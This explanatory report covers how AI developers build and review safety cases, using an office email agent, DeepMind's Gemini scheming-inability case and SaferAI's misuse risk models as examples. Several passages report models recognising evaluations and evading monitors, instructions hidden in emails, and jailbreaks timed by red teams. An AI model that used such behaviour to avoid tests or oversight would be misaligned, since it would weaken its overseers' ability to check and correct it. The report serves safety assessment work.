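Nobody knows k, so the team can calculate the result for a range of values. The last column shows where factors of that size have appeared. These factors come from other systems and other measurements, so they show what is plausible but are not estimates of k for this agent.

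| k | Limit on the real leak rate | Leaks a day | A factor of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 33 | All five premises hold |
| 2.5 | 0.8% | 83 | Largest error from using older conversations in the ChatGPT replay |
| 5 | 1.7% | 165 | Upper end of that replay's usual forecast errors |
| 10 | 3.3% | 330 | |
| 21 | 7% | 700 | The replay's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 |
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 | Effect of the explicit ban on internet access |

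Judging whether k could exceed the value at which a claim fails is often easier than estimating k. The claim "fewer than 1% of tasks" holds for any k up to 3, so somebody only has to judge whether k could exceed 3. For this agent it plainly could, as the larger factors in the table suggest. With the hierarchical model's bound of 0.7%, adjusted for leaks the grader misses, the claim fails once k passes about 1.3.

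### Narrowing k

**Replay of real traffic** can narrow k before release. The team could give the agent last month's requests, with a simulated mail server so that no real email is sent. The ChatGPT replays looked like tests about as rarely as real traffic did, but coding agents are more likely to notice a replay. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of them, against 0.76% in the original traffic. A judge model shown a replayed and an original transcript side by side mistook the replayed one for the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

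Replay also needs records that resemble the intended use. Williams and colleagues left out business customers and every conversation with an attached file, which would exclude most of an office agent's work. Replay is also likely to miss very rare events. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million.

**Staged release** measures the real leak rate, so the team no longer needs k for those users and that period. Suppose the agent starts with 100 tasks a day. If the real rate were 3.3%, the chance of at least one leak on the first day would be 97%. Thirty days without a leak would put the upper bound on the rate at about 0.1%, if the tasks are independent and somebody notices every leak. However, any leak exposes a real customer's record. Early users may also be unusually careful, and attackers may not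 take an interest until the agent is widely used.

Reynolds suggests a shadow phase first, in which the system works alongside staff but none of its output takes effect. The agent would draft emails while clerks kept writing and sending their own. This harms nobody, but the agent's drafts would get no replies, so the team would miss leaks that happen late in an exchange.

**Monitoring** covers the full workload and every later version, but it counts only the leaks it detects, so the team has to correct for missed leaks as it did for the grader. A monitor that reads emails only after they are sent also can't prevent the leaks it finds. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools. It reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when told to. A falling leak count could therefore mean that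 the agent is safer or that the monitor is less effective. The team should plant known leaks from time to time to find out which.

Monitoring is useful only if its results can change the claim. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. The office agent's team can make such a revision depend less on judgement by recording, before release, the k it assumed, who chose it and why. If it assumed k = 3, its limit is about 100 leaks a day, and 150 confirmed leaks in one day would mean that either k or the original bound was wrong.

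## Combining evidence into one argument

The office agent's team now has a limit on the leak rate in its test, a factor k for the step from test to use, and reasons for both scattered over several documents. Whoever decides on release has to see how these support one another and where the reasoning could fail. A safety case brings them together in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that "a system is safe for a given application in a given environment". AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, which set out a research programme on safety cases for AI in 2024, took this definition from a British defence standard.

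### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often write safety cases in a notation called claims-arguments-evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and evidence is a record such as a test result or an error log. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. The case forms a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

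Suppose the main claim about the office agent is that it will leak in fewer than 1% of tasks during its first three months. Given the tested limit, this holds for any k up to 3. The case then rests on ten sub-claims. Five concern the test: the transcripts are complete, the exclusions were fair, the grader's error rates are right, the runs were independent, and the arithmetic is correct. The other five are the premises behind k, which range from realistic test tasks to a system that does not change. These premises need to hold only well enough to keep k at 3 or below.

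Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a hypothetical example of a step that looks complete but is not. They take a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyber misuse and expand the part about new types of attack. This part claims that the developer would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has three sub-claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five more, and the model goes offline within another one. These add up to seven days only if no time passes between the steps. Barrett and colleagues add this condition to the argument tree as a side-claim, so that readers can see and dispute it.

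### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in the case. The doubt can be about the claim, the evidence, or the link between them.

| Type of defeater | What it attacks | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | In a pilot, clerks find 12 leaks in 400 tasks |
| Undermining | The evidence | The people who calibrated the grader labelled their sample in a hurry |
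| Undercutting | The inference from evidence to claim | The agent recognised the test, so its clean runs may not reflect real use |

Developers have a motive to find their own argument convincing, so Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to search for defeaters, explicitly trying to break the case. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, who can argue for one side because somebody else argues for the other.

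The team can answer a defeater by showing that it is wrong, by changing the system or the claim, or by accepting it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, sort residual doubts by the risk they pose. A doubt whose risk is above the threshold of concern cannot stay in the case. Doubts below the threshold can stay, provided there are not too many of them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten undecided warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

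### What a rule can check

Once the side-claims are in the tree, each deductive step needs only two rules of logic: from A and B separately, infer "A and B"; from A and "if A then B", infer B. A program can check that each step follows these rules, but it can't check in the same way whether the evidence at the bottom of the tree supports the claims there, because no set of clean runs logically implies that the agent is safe. Somebody has to set a threshold for how strong that evidence must be. Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed and Barrett and colleagues applied, leaves that threshold to its users.

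A reviewer can check whether the important terms in an argument are defined by listing them and looking for a definition of each. This also helps to catch equivocation, where a word changes meaning partway through the argument. If "leak" means an attached record file in the evidence but any customer detail in the main claim, the argument fails even though every step may look valid.

A spreadsheet could check whether every defeater has an answer. Clarissa, the software for Assurance 2.0, also enforces the method's structure, calculates confidence and colours each part of the tree accordingly.

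A case can pass all three checks and still have a false premise, a poor definition or a weak answer to a defeater. The checks also can't reveal a defeater that nobody thought of. AISI expected that "most crucial details will rest on scientific debate" about experiments and their results, however much structure a case has.

### Proving a property of a component

The evidence for some sub-claims can be a proof. Suppose all the customer's email passes through a gateway, a server that decides which messages to send on. An engineer could prove from the gateway's code that it never sends a message to an address outside the company. The proof would cover every possible message, including those no tester would think of, and would hold however the model behaved.

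The proof needs its own side-claims. The server must be running the code that the engineer analysed, the list of company addresses must be right, and the agent must have no way to send mail without going through the gateway. An inspector can check these, but with less certainty than the proof provides.

Somebody must then judge whether "no email leaves the company" captures what the customer means by a leak. Some outside contractors have company addresses, so the gateway would deliver a record to them. The agent could also put the record in a shared folder that outsiders can open. The rule is also too strict, since it blocks harmless replies to customers and suppliers, which may be much of the agent's work. A list of approved outside addresses would fix that, and the engineer could still prove that the gateway obeys the list, but the proof would not help anyone choose the addresses.

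Proving something similar about the model is much harder. In 2024, AISI considered it unclear whether formal proofs could scale to frontier models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long doubted whether these methods are practical even for more modest software. Unless that changes, the proofs in a safety case will mostly concern the software around the model.

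### Ten sub-claims at 95%

Most of the office agent's sub-claims have no proof, so the team might try to state how confident it is in each. If it is 95% confident in each of the ten, and the sub-claims are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

If the team doesn't know how the ten sub-claims depend on one another, it can say only that the probability of all ten being true is between 50% and 95%. The probability is 95% if the sub-claims are always either all true or all false. It is 50% if no two can be false at once, because the ten 5% chances of being false then add up to 50%. These limits are called Fréchet bounds, and the team needs information about the dependence to narrow them.

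The 60% is a degree of belief, unlike the 95% attached to the statistical limit on the leak rate. It expresses confidence that the argument establishes the main claim, which could be true even if the argument fails. For example, the agent might leak in fewer than 1% of tasks even if the runs were not independent.

All ten sub-claims are necessary here, so each one added lowers the overall confidence. Sub-claims can combine differently in other arguments, and Bloomfield and Rushby use three sub-claims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence, to show how much the result depends on how they relate.

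| How the three sub-claims relate | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their dependence is unknown (lowest possible value) | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | 61% |
| All are necessary, and each becomes more likely once the earlier ones hold | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | 85% |
| All address the same doubts and overlap completely | 90% |
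| Each removes doubts about the same claim, independently of the others | 99.7% |

Everyone who picks the same row will get the same answer, but picking the row takes judgement. The last row is the most tempting, and it needs the strongest assumption. In another of their examples, an engineer is 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from a separate analysis of the code. If the two methods fail independently, the doubts multiply to 0.5% and confidence rises to 99.5%. If the engineer is only 90% sure that the methods are independent enough, the formula gives 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, because the formula assigns zero confidence to the conclusion if the side-claim about independence is false. A reader who took 89.5% literally would conclude that the extra analysis had made the program less trustworthy.

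### Likelihood ratios

Confidence in a claim can be high because the evidence is strong or because everyone believed the claim beforehand. A likelihood ratio isolates the contribution of the evidence:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

The new odds that a claim is true are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a clean test is twice as likely if the office agent's claim is true as if it is false. A customer who started at even odds should then move to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

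Now the team runs a second set of templates, also with a ratio of 2, and again finds no leak. If the two tests are independent, the ratios multiply to 4 and the customer reaches 80%. But if the second set repeats the first with different customer names, anyone who had seen the first result could have predicted the second. The second result adds a ratio of 1, so the total is still 2. In general, the second ratio has to be worked out with the first result already known:

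combined ratio = first ratio × P(second result if true, given the first) / P(second result if false, given the first)

A second test is therefore most valuable when it could catch failures that the first would miss. Reading the office agent's transcripts for details it typed adds more than another search for attachments. It is hard to say how much more, because someone has to estimate how often an unsafe agent would pass both tests.

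### A cyber-misuse argument in numbers

Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify parts of the cyber-misuse argument. They first needed the probabilities of future events, such as executives switching off a profitable model. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and assigned them 40 professional roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered in up to five rounds, stopping early if their estimates were close enough.

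As a check, the panel forecast 100 questions that had already been settled on the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities for these questions were better calibrated than the site's human forecasts, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened.

The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the template would hold. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, including those for cyber risks outpacing monitoring (71%) and serious attacks staying undisclosed (69%). The eighth, for a model scheming and getting past fine-tuning, was 19%. If these estimates are right, the chance that none of the eight holds is at most 27%, however the defeaters depend on one another, and about 0.03% if they are independent. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the case to remove or reduce most of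 the defeaters.

Across ten repetitions of the whole procedure, the estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. The paper counts this consistency as an advantage over human experts. It makes the procedure repeatable, but fifty copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

For the seven-day claim, Barrett and colleagues assumed probabilities for illustration, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three sub-claims given their evidence. Side-claims brought the number of components to seven. Multiplying the seven probabilities gave a confidence of 20%, while the more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero. To reach 95% for this small fragment of the full safety case, each component would need a probability of about 99.3%.

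Barrett and colleagues found several reasons why the numbers were hard to use. Nobody can readily justify a figure of 99.3% for a judgement about how a company will behave under pressure. The sub-claims are not independent, because the same team and budget may serve both monitoring and shutdown. A more thorough case also scores worse under either formula, because each extra step adds doubt. Some doubts concern kinds of attack that nobody has yet imagined, so nobody can estimate the risk of missing them. They still recommend assessing confidence, because working through the questions improved the argument even when the totals were not credible.

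### Whether to use numbers at all

Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed both multiplying confidences and adding doubts, but now agree that these methods are of limited use in general. When they recalculated the seven-day example, they still multiplied the confidences because each step depends on the success of the one before. They left out the side-claim about delays and got about 22%.

They would use numbers only after reviewers have checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters. Numbers can then help reviewers compare two arguments, find the weakest part of one, or decide how much effort to spend on a less dangerous system. Their historical examples support both using numbers and being wary of them. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials read the words "fair chance" differently, and a number might have exposed the disagreement. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical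 risk estimates while engineers were seriously worried about the seals in cold weather.

One of their formulas shows how a rough number can guide work on the office agent. If P is the confidence that the argument is right, then

overall risk = P × (risk if it is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

In an invented example, the probability P that the argument is right is 60%, and the leak rate is 1% if it is right and 10% if it is wrong. The overall rate is then 4.6%, or 460 leaks a day. Running enough extra tests to halve the 1% would reduce the total only to 430 a day. Raising P to 80% by settling doubts about the premises would reduce it to 280. Over a wide range of values, the team would do better to strengthen the argument than to add tests.

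The best-known case against quantified confidence is a study by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway that NASA published. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods and found that every one could produce implausible results. With some methods, 19 strong sub-claims can hide a very weak one. Another method gave 90.0% confidence in a system's safety when the assessor was 99.9% sure that the list of hazards was complete, and still gave 86.4% when the assessor was 0.01% sure. Graydon and Holloway also objected that inventors usually illustrate their methods with examples instead of testing them. Practitioners seem to share these doubts. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 participants had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

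Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would never reach these calculations, because a reviewer would already have rejected a claim held at 0.01%. This deals with the extreme cases by relying on the earlier review, where someone has to decide whether a sub-claim held at 70% is good enough to count as true. Bloomfield and Rushby also support their new formulas with worked examples, some with probabilities they describe as "plucked from the air", so the objection about testing still applies.

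### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about the risk of covert scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. If both premises are true, it follows that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming.

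Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used Assurance 2.0 to examine this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, a total of roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified the intended main claim before the review started and was able to comment on a draft.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. DeepMind's text refers to internal deployment, and the model card cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers also could not tell whether "internal" meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They had to define "severe harm" themselves, as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths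 or thousands of casualties.

They then looked for counter-examples to the premise about stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents nearly all human employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. Two software failures caused large losses without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

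The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so strictly only CrowdStrike is a counter-example, but one is enough to refute a universal statement about oversight. Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind's reasoning was about deliberate, covert harm. They show that a single bad change can get past ordinary controls. This makes it less plausible that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth, but it does not show how much stealth it would need.

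The reviewers also judged whether each test result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They rated the evidence on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. For both abilities, they rated the tests as "moderate" confirmation that the model lacked the behaviour measured in those tasks, but only "weak" confirmation that it lacked the ability that would matter in deployment.

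One reason was that the tests overlapped. In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. If each test had a likelihood ratio of 2 (an invented figure), the combined ratio would be 2,048 for eleven independent tests but 8 for three. The tests also mostly examined the model alone, whereas in use it may get useful information from its instructions, memory or earlier sessions.

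The reviewers declined to publish likelihood figures in the review because they considered the necessary estimates highly subjective and the pieces of evidence too dependent on one another. More precise arithmetic also would not settle the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right ability and whether the results would carry over to real use. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but its outputs were of little direct use to them.

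Their list of 20 defeaters includes ten that DeepMind had already raised. For example, DeepMind had acknowledged that AI agents may act faster than their overseers and that its comparisons with human performance were few and noisy. It still expected the case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate these risks or explain why they were acceptable. A simple rule requiring an answer to every defeater would have exposed these omissions.

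Some of the other faults are departures from the conventions of a method that Bloomfield helped create. For instance, the method's guidance discourages arguing that a model lacks one ability or the other, although that step is logically valid. The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it as research, the missing engineering documents matter much less, but the CrowdStrike example and the overlapping tests matter just as much. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and open tests, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

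### What established practice would add

Feakins and colleagues think the problem starts earlier, with what AI researchers took from safety engineering. In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly written theirs at the end of development, to justify a release. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design, not because the test planes didn't crash.

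The developer would start with a list of hazards. For each one, they would first try to remove the hazard, then try to make it less likely or less severe, and then record what risk remains and who accepted it. For the office agent, the team would ask why it can open every customer record before running 1,200 tests. If most tasks need only a name and a delivery date, removing access to the rest would prevent many leaks that the team could only have counted by testing.

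The outside reviewers similarly argued that tests of a model cannot justify a high-stakes deployment without evidence about the organisation, such as how it controls updates and who can stop a release. Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with an argument about the hazards of deceptive models and of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument uses evidence from published research rather than from one real system, so it shows what a fuller case would contain but not whether a developer could complete one.

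Longer safety cases could make it even harder to tell whether the people behind them understand the system. In their paper on decision-makers' understanding, Barrett and colleagues warn that a good safety case is a weaker sign of this understanding than it used to be. With time pressure and AI-written documents, a case can now read well even if nobody has thought it through.

They propose checking the understanding separately. The first part is a document showing that the argument is coherent, rests on facts, agrees with outside sources or explains why it differs, and uses simplifications that are true enough for the decision. The second is the decision-maker's own statement of how they understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and how it is framed. In a trial on the fictional robot maker, they found that writing this down led them to change both the system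 and its safety argument.

The office agent's case makes this kind of simplification by treating ten runs of the same template as independent. An examiner could ask the manager who will sign the release what happens if the runs are not independent. A manager who understands the case would predict that the tested limit more than doubles under the team's hierarchical model, so the main claim holds only for a much smaller k.

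## Using expert estimates where tests give no number

The office agent's safety case covers honest mistakes. Suppose the customer also worries about attacks, in which an outsider hides instructions in an incoming email to make the agent send out records. The team can plant such instructions in test emails and count how often they work. But the harm also depends on how many criminals will try, what they could steal without the agent, and whether the customer's other defences work. No test of the agent measures these things, so people have to estimate them.

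### A chain of quantities

A risk model breaks a harm down into quantities that people can measure or estimate separately and then combine. For misuse, a common form is

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

For the office agent, with invented values, the chain might look like this:

| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
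| Attackers in a year | 20 | Experts' estimate |
| Attempts by each attacker | 15 | Experts' estimate |
| Attempts that make the agent send a record | 2% | Measured with planted instructions |
| Share of those emails that get past the customer's mail filter | 50% | Tests of the filter, adjusted by experts for attackers who adapt |
| Cost of each theft | $50,000 | Experts' estimate from past incidents |

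The product is three thefts a year, costing $150,000. If the same attackers would have managed one theft anyway by deceiving a clerk, the agent adds only two, or $100,000. If there are 200 attackers instead of 20, all these totals are ten times higher, and no amount of testing the agent would reveal how many attackers there are.

The research organisation SaferAI has published nine models of this kind for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the yearly damage from each type of attack, first without AI and then with it. In one model, gangs of about ten people break into small and medium-sized firms, copy their data, encrypt their systems and demand a ransom. Without AI, the estimate is

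10 gangs × 200 attacks each × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The figure of ten gangs is itself calculated from other estimates. The modellers start with 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its developers, and assume that 200 of these are gangs of the right size. They then take the 40% that target firms of this size, the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and the 29% of those that get in through a software flaw. Some of these shares come from industry surveys and others are assumptions. The modellers put the number of gangs between 1 and 40, and varying it across that range alone moves the total from about $10 million to about $410 million.

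They also compared the result with known figures. When scaled up to all such criminals, the model implies about $600 million a year in ransoms, while one estimate of actual payments in 2024 was $813 million. The two figures are reassuringly close, but ransoms make up only about a fifth of the modelled damage, and the comparison can't show whether the model is right about the effect of AI.

### Asking the experts

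Hardly any data link an AI model's abilities to crime, so SaferAI asks experts for estimates. It uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In the classic Delphi method, the experts never meet and revise their estimates after reading an anonymous summary. Barrett and colleagues imitated this form with copies of a language model. In the IDEA protocol, the experts talk to each other between two rounds of estimates. They don't have to agree, because a formula combines their final answers.

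In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour pilot in which they asked experts to estimate how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of an AI model. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%. To describe the AI's ability, they used Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They chose five puzzles, with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours, and for each one asked for an estimate assuming it was the hardest the AI could solve.

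The first step is choosing experts who understand both AI and the crime being modelled. Few people do, and even fewer of them have time to take part. SaferAI invited 20 people to the pilot and 11 accepted, but only five gave usable estimates for the hardest puzzle. It approached 43 people for the ransomware model, and nine took part. People who agree to spend weeks estimating AI risk may not hold typical views of it, and a panel of nine is too small to show whether their views are typical.

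Experts can read the same question differently, so its wording matters. In the pilot, some experts were unsure whether the AI could solve the puzzle every time or just once, and how well the victim was defended. The organisers excluded two people who had misread the question. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) removed part of this ambiguity by specifying that the AI solves the puzzle more than nine times out of ten. The office agent's team would have to be just as exact about whether an attack "succeeds" when the agent drafts the email, sends it, or gets it past the filter.

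Each expert then makes a first estimate alone, so that nobody just follows the most senior or confident person. In the full protocol, each expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the first two. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence compared with asking everyone for a 90% range.

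In the discussion, experts compare reasons and clear up misunderstandings. For the pilot's easiest puzzle, one expert first answered 75%, far above the others, and came down to 30% after the discussion. But discussion can also make experts converge for worse reasons. The pilot's two groups talked separately. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that solving puzzles meant little, because puzzles are tidy and real malware is messy.

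The experts then made their second and final estimates. For the hardest puzzle, group A's estimates were 70%, 70% and 75%, and both of group B's were 38%. Almost none of the experts had changed their estimates by more than a few points, and none had heard the other group's argument. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports that the groups' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points over all five puzzles. Agreement among people who have just talked to each other is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups. The paper also reports that a panel of language models came within 5 points of one human panel.

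### Three ways to pool five answers

Suppose the office agent's team asks five experts to estimate the chance that criminals will use the agent to steal the customer's whole database within a year. They answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The theft would cost $10 million.

| Pooling rule | Pooled probability | Expected loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Median (the middle answer) | 1% | $100,000 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.4% | $144,000 |
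| Plain average | 5.3% | $532,000 |

To get the second figure, the team converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

Anyone can repeat these calculations, but the choice between them changes the expected loss by a factor of five. The plain average makes sense if one of the experts is probably right and nobody knows which. The highest answer, 20%, then contributes four of the 5.3 percentage points. The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense if every expert's answer is a noisy estimate of the same probability, and it treats errors in either direction alike. However, one extremely low answer can drag it down. If the first expert had said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the geometric result would have fallen to about 0.4%, while the average would hardly have changed. The median ignores extreme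 answers, which helps if the expert who gave one misread the question, but not if that expert knows something the others don't.

The team should register its pooling rule with the rest of its plan and publish the five answers and the reasons for them. The expert who said 0.1% may have assumed that the agent can't open the whole database, and the team can check whether that's true.

No rule for pooling estimates can resolve a disagreement like the one in the pilot. For the hardest puzzle, the average of the five final estimates is 58%. Like the psychiatrists' averaged ratings, this matches nobody's view. The median is 70%, but only because three of the five remaining experts were in group A.

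Averaging the experts' estimates of each quantity before multiplying them can also give a result that no expert believes. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks with a 1% success rate and another expects 10 attacks with a 10% success rate. Both expect one successful attack, but the averages are 55 attacks and 5.5%, which multiply to about three successes. SaferAI avoids this by running a simulation thousands of times. In each run, it picks one expert at random, with equal probability, draws every quantity from that expert's ranges and multiplies them.

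### Scoring the experts

Calibration applies to ranges as well as to single probabilities, so a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time. Evaluators can test this by asking the expert questions with known answers. If the expert gives 90% ranges for 20 such questions, about 18 should contain the answer. A well-calibrated expert would get 14 or fewer only about 1% of the time, so a score that low strongly suggests overconfidence.

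Some studies use these scores as weights. The best-known method, Roger Cooke's classical model, gives experts weight if their ranges contain the right share of the answers, and more weight if the ranges are also narrow. Experts who score too badly get no weight. In the office agent's example, halving the weight of the expert who said 20% would lower the plain average from 5.3% to 3.7%, and removing that expert would lower it to 1.7%.

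Weighting experts by past accuracy has the advantage of relying on their record instead of their reputation. But somebody has to choose the questions used to measure accuracy, and skill at estimating last year's ransom payments may be weak evidence of skill at estimating the effect of an AI that doesn't exist yet. Rare events also make accuracy hard to measure. Suppose one expert gives each of 20 independent events a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. Even if the first expert is right, there is an 82% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the record would slightly favour the second expert.

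SaferAI trained its experts with simple calibration exercises but did not weight them by the results. For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as someone who knows that colleagues disagree arguably should. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. This measures whether experts are suitably humble about disagreement, but not whether they are well calibrated, because the whole group could be wrong.

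Murray and colleagues also checked the estimates without AI. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three, so this reviewer was not simply approving every number. But one person catching three planted errors doesn't show that the other nine figures were right.

### From benchmark scores to damage

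With enough expert estimates, SaferAI can convert a test score into a figure for harm. For the ransomware model, each expert considered up to ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, making as many as 50 sets of estimates, and then repeated the process after the discussion. A developer can then use a new model's score to look up the estimated damage without assembling another panel. This works only within the range of the tests, because they can't measure how far a model's ability exceeds the hardest puzzle.

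The nine experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and the spread grew with the AI's ability. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no upper limit. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. The experts also disagreed sharply about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. Neither of the two benchmarks tests negotiation, so they were guessing at the link between the two skills as well as the size of the effect.

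In seven of the nine models, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the estimated damage. But in eight of the nine, language models provided the estimates instead of experts. In the ransomware model, where SaferAI used both, the human panel's estimate of the increase was sometimes more than ten times the language models' estimate. The direction of the results is therefore more believable than their size, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

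Other surveys have asked about an ability directly, without using a benchmark. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts estimated the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026. Their median estimate was roughly three times as high when they assumed that AI able to build such worms was widely available. Evaluators still need a separate test to establish whether a given model has this ability.

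### From time spent evading safeguards to risk

A second published model starts from a test of safeguards. Developers often report how long hired attackers took to get an AI model to answer forbidden requests. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* discusses what such a result should mean for a release, and cites a worked answer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025). Their hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm by helping novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

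The argument assumes that safeguards work mainly by wasting an attacker's time. A red team tries to get a list of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long each member spends on getting round the safeguards. It tests account bans separately, and adds the time a banned user would need to get a new account. The expected harm per year is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage per successful attempt, f(t) the distribution of how long attackers are willing to keep going, and p(t) the chance of success after working for a time t. The developer calculates R with the protected assistant and again with no assistant at all. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

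Here is an example with invented numbers. Ten novices a year each work for 100 days and then give up, and a success would cause $1 billion in damage. Each has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 5% chance with an unprotected assistant, so that assistant would add $400 million a year in expected damage. If a novice makes two requests a day and spends half a day per request getting round the safeguards, each day of useful work takes two days. The novice then achieves as much in 100 days with the protected assistant as in 50 days with the unprotected one. If the chance of success after 50 days with the unprotected assistant is 2%, the protected assistant adds 1 percentage point to each novice's chance, or $100 million a year in expected damage.

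| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year, damage per success, attackers' patience, chance of success without AI | Experts' estimates |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant, requests per day | Experts' estimates, informed by tests of dangerous abilities |
| Time spent getting round the safeguards | Measured by the red team |

The red team supplies only the last row. If the experts double their estimate of the number of attempts, the estimated added risk doubles too, however carefully the red team worked. In the safety case, expert assessment is the only evidence listed for several important claims, including that the list of harmful requests is representative and that the model's inputs are cautious.

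The model is still useful for questions about timing. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if somebody found a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for any request. With their illustrative settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to make use of the help. A developer that promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore be fast enough. That response would be far too slow for harms that take only a few requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave those cases open. They call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but consider an uncertain model better than none.

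### False precision

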